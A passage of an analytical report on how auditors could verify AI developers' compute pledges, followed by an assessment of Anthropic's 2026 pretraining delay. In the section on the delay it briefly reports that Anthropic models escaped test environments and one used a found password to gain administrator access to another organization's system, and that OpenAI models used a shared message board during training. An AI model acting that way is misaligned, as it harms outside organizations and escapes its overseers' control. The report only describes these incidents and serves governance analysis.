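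Chips also report telemetry, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such readings once a second on nine types of GPU. They ran 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 others, such as scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining, for a total of about 117 GPU-hours. Their program identified with 98.2% accuracy whether a chip was running a training workload. Programs trained on readings from one type of data center GPU were still more than 90% accurate on another.

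This is the broadest of the experiments and the cheapest method, since it needs no new equipment and doesn't slow the chips down. But the program misidentified about 3% of non-training work as training. At that rate, if a developer had 340,000 chips serving customers, it would wrongly flag roughly 10,000 of them. The largest test used eight GPUs, whereas large training runs use tens of thousands. Gargiulo and Kulp add that telemetry passes through software that the operator controls, so an auditor who doesn't trust the operator can't rely on telemetry alone. This is less of a problem for a cloud company that monitors its customers, because it runs that software itself.

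An operator can lower the detection rates of these methods by disguising its training, though this can require much more compute.

### Fingerprinting network traffic

Cankaya and colleagues propose recording everything that enters or leaves a data center without revealing it. A device on every outside connection calculates a hash, a short code computed from the traffic. The auditor receives only the hashes and the times, while the developer keeps the data. Later, the auditor picks some of the hashes and asks for the data behind them, which goes to a secure cluster where the auditor can test whether the declared work produced the recorded outputs.

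Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. Optical splitters give the developer a copy of everything the auditor receives, so the developer can confirm that no secrets leave with the hashes. The design is meant for sites with 100,000 chips or more.

The device makes it hard to take the results of hidden work out of the building, provided that inspectors have made sure there are no other connections. It doesn't detect the work directly. The researchers have not built the device, but they expect a demonstration version to take a small team of engineers a few months.

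### Searching for undeclared chips

All of these measurements require the auditor to know where the chips are. Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from manufacture to destruction and checking the locations and owners of random samples. This is feasible because only a handful of companies can make advanced AI chips or their most specialized parts. Chips that leave the factory before tracking begins are harder to find.

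Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and the large facilities it has identified hold about 15% of the total. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, but that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for.

Satellite pictures reveal large sites by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks unusual on a building of its size. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Scher and colleagues would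 add physical inspections and electricity records, which governments can share more easily than other intelligence.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the length of the pledge. At 4×10^14 useful FLOP per chip per second, 100,000 H100-equivalents can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, short enough to fit within a six-week halt. With 10,000, the same run takes 289 days, so a site of that size matters only if the pledge is much longer. A company would find secrecy harder than a government would. At the price of Anthropic's TPU systems, 100 megawatts of chips cost about $3.5 billion, and the company would have to hide that spending from its lenders and financial auditors.

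For a company, rented chips are probably a more realistic gap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a cloud provider could audit each customer's use. From its allocation and billing records, the provider calculates

compute = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips.

A customer that uses 10,000 H100-equivalents at a fifth of their peak speed for 30 days performs about 10^25 FLOP. If it does the same with each of ten providers, the total is 10^26 FLOP, but each provider records only a tenth of that. The paper therefore recommends that providers share information about their customers. To check a single developer's pledge, the auditor could require the developer to list every provider it rents from, then ask each provider to confirm the amounts.

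*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues for monitoring the large known clusters even though small secret sites may remain whatever the auditor does. These clusters hold most of the compute, so a violator would want to use them, and inspectors could keep forbidden methods off them.

### Which pledges measurements could confirm

| Method | Halt to pretraining | Limit on R&D's share | Freeze on capacity | Evidence so far |
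|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting with re-running | Best overall fit | Shows what the work was, but not whom it was for | Unnecessary | Designs; no full-scale test |
| Limited links between groups of chips | Strong at sites that only serve customers | Rules out large training runs there | No help | Proposal that uses existing equipment |
| Power meter for the building | Detects large training runs of any kind | Little help | Rough check on total capacity | Simulation |
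| Probe on each chip's supply | Detects training on that chip | Little help | No help | One GPU |
| Chip telemetry | Detects training if the readings are genuine | Separates training from inference | No help | Up to eight GPUs at once |
| Traffic fingerprints | Help to confirm declared work | Could help to show what went to customers | No help | Design |
| Chip tracking and searches | Limit the size of any hidden run | Supply the total | Essential | Partly in use |

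An auditor could confirm a capacity freeze with an inventory, rental records and a search for other sites. Electricity use is a cross-check but can't replace the inventory, because a developer can add capacity without drawing more power by swapping old chips for more efficient ones.

How easily an auditor can verify a halt to pretraining depends largely on what else the pledge allows. If the developer promised to stop all training at a site, any persistent rhythm in the site's power use would need explaining. But most developers would want to continue reinforcement learning or adapt existing models during a halt. That work also produces a rhythm, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify which run a rhythm comes from or how large the run is. The auditor would have to confirm the permitted training by re-running parts of it or reading the code. A practical arrangement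 would keep all permitted training at a few declared sites, which the auditor examines closely, and use meters or limited links at the rest.

A limit on R&D's share of compute is the hardest to confirm by measurement. Much research now consists of inference, and an auditor can't tell from power readings whether a paying customer or an employee requested it. Even re-running every job wouldn't reveal this, because the results would be the same whoever ordered the work. Measurements can establish the total chip-hours and perhaps the part that went into training. For the rest, the auditor has to rely on customers' bills and interviews with staff. As more research becomes inference, measurements will cover less of what such a pledge limits.

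### What an auditor could use now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rates the readiness of 20 methods. Cloud billing records and rough power monitoring are usable now, and so are programs that classify the work on chips, if the operator cooperates. Secure counters inside the chips that add up their operations are much further off. By one estimate Ansari cites, they would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread. Ansari also found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. The October simulation now provides some, but not from a real data center.

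Equipment is another obstacle. Precise accounting might need a sensor for every chip, which Baker and colleagues say would mean making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but less accurate.

Scher and Thiergart point out that greater access can often replace missing technology. This helps a company more than rival governments, because a company can let an auditor it trusts read the code of its large jobs, while a government might treat that code as a military secret. A developer that wanted to prove it had halted pretraining in early 2027 could let the auditor count its chips, check its rental bills and install power meters, and it could build its new customer sites with limited networking. The auditor would still have to rely partly on reading code and questioning engineers to check that any remaining training was permitted, because the secure clusters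 for re-running it exist only as designs or small pilots.

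## A worked judgment: Anthropic's delayed training run of 2026

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Meanwhile, the company is receiving a very large block of rented computing capacity. The delay was still under way in early December, so nobody can reach a final judgment on it before January.

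### What Anthropic announced

StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. The delay is mainly for protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment. Amodei added that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

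Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists what the company says it is doing during the delay. It has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and begun to replace outside software with its own. For alignment, it is improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks. It also assesses whether a major new algorithm is safe and easy to monitor before using it in training. Dozens of technical employees had already moved to safety and security projects, and more than 100 others were following.

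Along with the delay, Anthropic is holding back general release of new frontier models until its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, improve. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it also won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei calls this wait an experiment. Gould and Bostock report that he describes such waiting periods as "a control rod" for AI that helps to build AI.

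All three measures bind only Anthropic, and Anthropic decides whether it has complied. They differ in what they limit and for how long.

| | Pretraining delay | 14-day wait | Hold on general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The start of one pretraining run | Use of a new frontier model in capabilities research | Public access to new frontier models |
| Baseline | A planned start in November | The day training ends | None |
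| How long it lasts | At least six weeks, until January or later | 14 days for each model | Until the classifiers improve |
| What ends it | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress | The calendar | Anthropic is satisfied with its classifiers |
| What it leaves free | Smaller research, reinforcement learning, new chips | Alignment, safety and security research | Anything short of general release |

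Amodei describes these actions, which the company hopes "to formalize over time", as first steps toward the laws he wants. For now they rest on his announcement as chief executive, and he could change them with another.

### The delay in the prospectus and in the essay

Anthropic had disclosed a delay five weeks earlier, in the October 26 prospectus. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic described the decision to delay pretraining as recent and put the delay at "more than a month".

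The dates in the two documents are compatible but imprecise. A move from November to January could be a delay of 32 days (November 30 to January 1) to 91 days (November 1 to January 31). A delay of exactly six weeks ends in January only if Anthropic had planned to start on November 20 or later. A planned start of November 1 would make the delay at least 61 days. The company could clear this up by publishing one date.

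The run's November start was still in the future when Anthropic filed the document, though some coverage gave the impression that a run had stopped partway. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that the company had "paused training" of its next flagship model for more than a month. Both documents probably describe the same decision. The run may have first been due in September, and Anthropic may have already moved it once, but Amodei would then have had a longer delay to take credit for and little reason to leave it out.

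Anthropic's accounts of the delay differ more in their reasons than in their dates. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it delayed the run to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported the same reason on November 19, the day the shares began trading. Eleven days later, Amodei added alignment as a reason. The addition matters because any company would guard secrets worth billions of dollars, whether or not it thought AI was advancing too fast.

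There is an innocent explanation for why one passage doesn't mention alignment. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi finds that the company treats alignment as a fairly ordinary problem throughout the filing and plays down its willingness to pay for safety. If that reading is right, the omission is weak evidence about why Anthropic delayed the run.

The difference also affects what a court could examine. Investors can sue over a false statement in the prospectus without proving intent, but the prospectus passage covers only theft. No regulator has confirmed the passage either. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

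Another disclosure in Anthropic's filing complicates Amodei's statement about incidents. According to NDTV, four Anthropic models escaped their testing environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, after an error left the environment connected to the internet. An early version of one model found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organization's system. Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. Those steps addressed a problem other than theft, so they don't contradict Amodei. But Anthropic did pause more than once in 2026, so anyone who cites "the pause" should say which one they mean.

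### The capacity arriving in the meantime

Anthropic expects to receive its SpaceXAI capacity in December, in the middle of the delay. It will then pay about $3.1 billion a month for that capacity, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1 Shows $895 Billion in Spending Commitments* (2026). That is nearly as much as Anthropic paid for all its compute in the third quarter, which cost about $9.9 billion, or $3.3 billion a month. Its total compute spending won't quite double, because it was already using some of SpaceX's chips in that quarter.

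Anthropic signed or amended the SpaceXAI agreements between May and October, and decided to delay the run some time before October 26. It may therefore have ordered part of this capacity after deciding on the delay. Such an order would be harder to excuse as an old contract, although customers were also waiting for capacity.

A company that delays a run to protect its weights has a good reason not to train the model in a competitor's building. But it could serve customers from the SpaceX sites, freeing chips elsewhere for training. The new capacity can speed up the delayed run even if the company never puts the new model on a SpaceX chip.

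### Whether Anthropic has kept its word

The expansion breaks none of Anthropic's promises. We can be highly confident of this because none of the three measures limits chips, and neither does the slower pace that Amodei called for in September.

It is less certain whether Anthropic is keeping to the delay itself. No public evidence suggests that it has started the run, but outsiders would see little if it had. For now, we judge with moderate confidence that Anthropic has kept its word.

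Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic's products kept shipping. This is true. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the shares were listed, so the company's sales schedule was hardly disrupted. But these launches did not break Anthropic's hold on releases, because the company announced it only on November 30. The hold will be difficult to break anyway, because the company has not said how accurate its classifiers must be. It could release a model after a small improvement in the classifiers and say it had met the condition.

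### Whether the expansion defeats the purpose

Amodei said the delay was meant only to improve security and alignment for one generation of models. The work Anthropic describes fits that purpose, and the new chips do little to undermine it. Confidence in this judgment is moderate because nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic.

Moving staff is the most persuasive part, because skilled researchers are scarce and a company that reassigns them gives up some of what they would otherwise have built. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi, so the 100 people it moved are about 2% of its staff. They make up a larger share of the teams that build models, and Mathur reports that they include some senior technical leaders.

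The 18,000 security fixes are weaker evidence, because the number alone doesn't show how serious the flaws were. Amodei also said AI was uncovering flaws on this scale across the industry, so Anthropic would probably have had to fix its own even if it hadn't delayed the training run.

Anthropic does have a real security problem to solve. Tech Trenches recounts that in April, on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, an unauthorized group gained access to the model, which the company had called too dangerous for the public. Adding sites makes this problem worse because the company has more copies of the weights to guard. The expansion would clearly defeat the purpose of the delay if Anthropic put the new model on rented chips before its protections were ready.

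Critics object more convincingly that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. It could start the run in January and call its security adequate, and without a published standard, no outsider could show otherwise. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic's general approach of wanting every leading developer to slow down but refusing to stop alone. He considers this rational for people who believe they would build AI more safely than their rivals.

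Lifland rejects that approach. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. The group expects making superintelligence safe to take many years. If it is right, six weeks is far too short for that, but still long enough to improve the security of one model.

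Anthropic's business gives more reason to question the 14-day wait. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Amodei objects only to the extreme case, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement or understanding, so he can pursue the plan and want a limit on it without contradicting himself. But a company that thinks its survival depends on this plan has a strong reason to choose a short wait.

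Money is unlikely to force Anthropic to end the delay early. According to thezvi, it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, before it sold shares to the public. Together, these are almost twice the $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic can therefore still afford to hold back for longer than six weeks, and if it doesn't, fear of its competitors is a more plausible reason than lack of money.

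### What the six weeks cost and gained

The delay will probably postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. We can be highly confident of this because research continues and the company is gaining chips, but we should have little confidence in an exact figure, such as the AI Futures Project's two to three days.

An invented example shows how much depends on the new capacity. Suppose that the run would have taken 100 days, that Anthropic can give it 50% more chips in January than in November, and that better algorithms cut the work by a factor of 1.23 over 42 days. The run then takes

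100 ÷ (1.5 × 1.23) ≈ 54 days.

The delayed run finishes 96 days after the original start date, four days earlier than planned. But a run that had started on time could have received the same extra chips. If they had arrived after 25 days, the remaining 75 days of work would have taken 50, and the run would have finished on day 75, 21 days before the delayed run. An evaluator would need Anthropic's original plan for the SpaceXAI chips to know which comparison is fair.

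The damage to Anthropic's position could be much larger. Amodei says that a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that they usually lead Chinese models by 6 to 12 months at most. Six weeks is 46% of a three-month lead, 23% of a six-month lead and 12% of a one-year lead.

Anthropic loses that much ground only if its rivals keep going. OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 because of safety concerns, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. RogerDearnaley thinks OpenAI's safety problems delayed it in the autumn by about as much time as Anthropic was giving up. If so, Anthropic's relative loss may be small.

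Anthropic has held back for longer before. In October, Amodei wrote that it had kept Mythos from release between February and June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches points out that those four months got little publicity compared with the six-week training delay. That also counts in Anthropic's favor, because it suggests the company sometimes gives up a real advantage without advertising it. But holding back a release does not restrict the company's own research.

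Anthropic's share price is a poor guide to what the delay cost the company. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, to $106.45, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. Tech Trenches takes the rise as a sign that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost, but admits that index funds had to buy the stock that day. Investors had also known since October about a delay of more than a month, so the price should already have reflected much of its expected cost.

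The 14-day wait affects researchers more often when new models arrive faster. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 came out 48 days apart. If Anthropic finished a frontier model every 48 days, its capabilities researchers would be without the newest one for 14 of every 48 days, or 29% of the time. At that pace, the 60-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require would always keep them at least one model behind. These estimates are rough because they use release dates instead of the dates when training ended. The 14-day wait would also add almost no delay if safety tests already kept each new model from researchers for two weeks.

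### How much outsiders can know

Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay from public evidence (high confidence), but the company probably did move the date (moderate confidence).

The legal risk of a false prospectus is one reason to believe the disclosure, as even Tech Trenches accepts. Another is that Anthropic first disclosed the delay among the risk factors, next to a warning that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors. That is an unlikely place to put a delay invented for publicity. Many employees would also know if the reassignments were a sham, and Jacob Young, another reader of StanislavKrym's post, expects someone would expose a fake pause. This reason is weaker, since an employee who moves to a security project may never have seen the training schedule.

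The best argument against the delay's significance came from a reader called Archimedes, who suggested that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. METR's work gives this some support, because it counted an unreleased Anthropic model whose training ended in September or October. A company with a new model to refine may be in no hurry to start another pretraining run. In that case, the November date could be genuine and the statement in the prospectus true, but the run would have slipped by several weeks even if Anthropic had no safety concerns.

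Suspicion of the company's timing is less useful. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came close to product launches and financing, but concedes that it can't prove anyone planned this. The essay also came when Anthropic needed goodwill. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, places it amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been the company's closest allies. A coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer. These circumstances may explain why Amodei publicized the delay on November 30, but they can't explain why Anthropic disclosed it to investors in October.

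Outsiders know even less about the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities work and what counts as exempt safety work, and that Amodei has not said that anyone checks the 14 days or publishes a log. Amodei wrote that an evaluator could judge which work is exempt. Until one does, there is no good basis for judging whether Anthropic complied.

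### OpenAI's pause earlier in the year

OpenAI had stopped some of its training a few months before. In August it announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, while its largest planned run was still on hold. *People must remain in control of the future* describes a September pause in training and evaluating OpenAI's most capable models. By one account, the largest run was on hold for a few weeks, but OpenAI has not given start and end dates, so it is unclear whether these were one pause or two.

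Outsiders have better evidence of why OpenAI paused than of why Anthropic delayed its run. NDTV links OpenAI's pause to the hack of Hugging Face. According to KTVU, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself about a week before OpenAI took responsibility. Thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* says the investigation also revealed that OpenAI's models had been able to use what amounted to a shared message board during months of training. Anthropic cites no such event for its delay, so people have to take its motive largely on trust.

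OpenAI's pause was also broader, covering reinforcement learning and evaluation as well as the largest run. The timing of Anthropic's delay is easier to check, because the company named the months when the run would have started and when it may now start. Anthropic also described the delay in a document that investors can sue over.

### Records that would change the verdicts

Anthropic holds most of the records that could settle these points.

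| Verdict | Record | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its word | Start date and first checkpoints of the next pretraining run | A start before January would break the announced delay |
| Kept its word | Log of jobs that used each new frontier model in its first 14 days | Capabilities research in the log would break the wait |
| Kept its word | Classifier test results before and after the hold | A general release without improvement would break the hold |
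| Serves its purpose | Written security and alignment standard, dated before the run | Starting below that standard would defeat the purpose |
| Serves its purpose | List of sites that hold the new model's weights | Early use of poorly protected sites would defeat the security purpose |
| Small effect | Weekly division of compute from November to January, with the original plan | A large cut in total capabilities research would mean a longer real delay |
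| Small effect | Planned and actual size and length of the delayed run | A much shorter run would mean that Anthropic had recovered most of the time |
| Delay probably real | Training plan from before October 26 | A firm November date would raise confidence; a tentative one would lower it |
| Delay probably real | Records of when the previous model would finish its later training | A date in December or January would support the view that the run would have waited anyway |

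METR's embedded staff at Anthropic could examine many of these records without publishing them. METR also saw data on pretraining during its study of the company, which ended on October 29, so its staff may already know when Anthropic had planned to start the run. If Anthropic asked, they could confirm the original date, and later the actual one, without revealing anything about how the model works.
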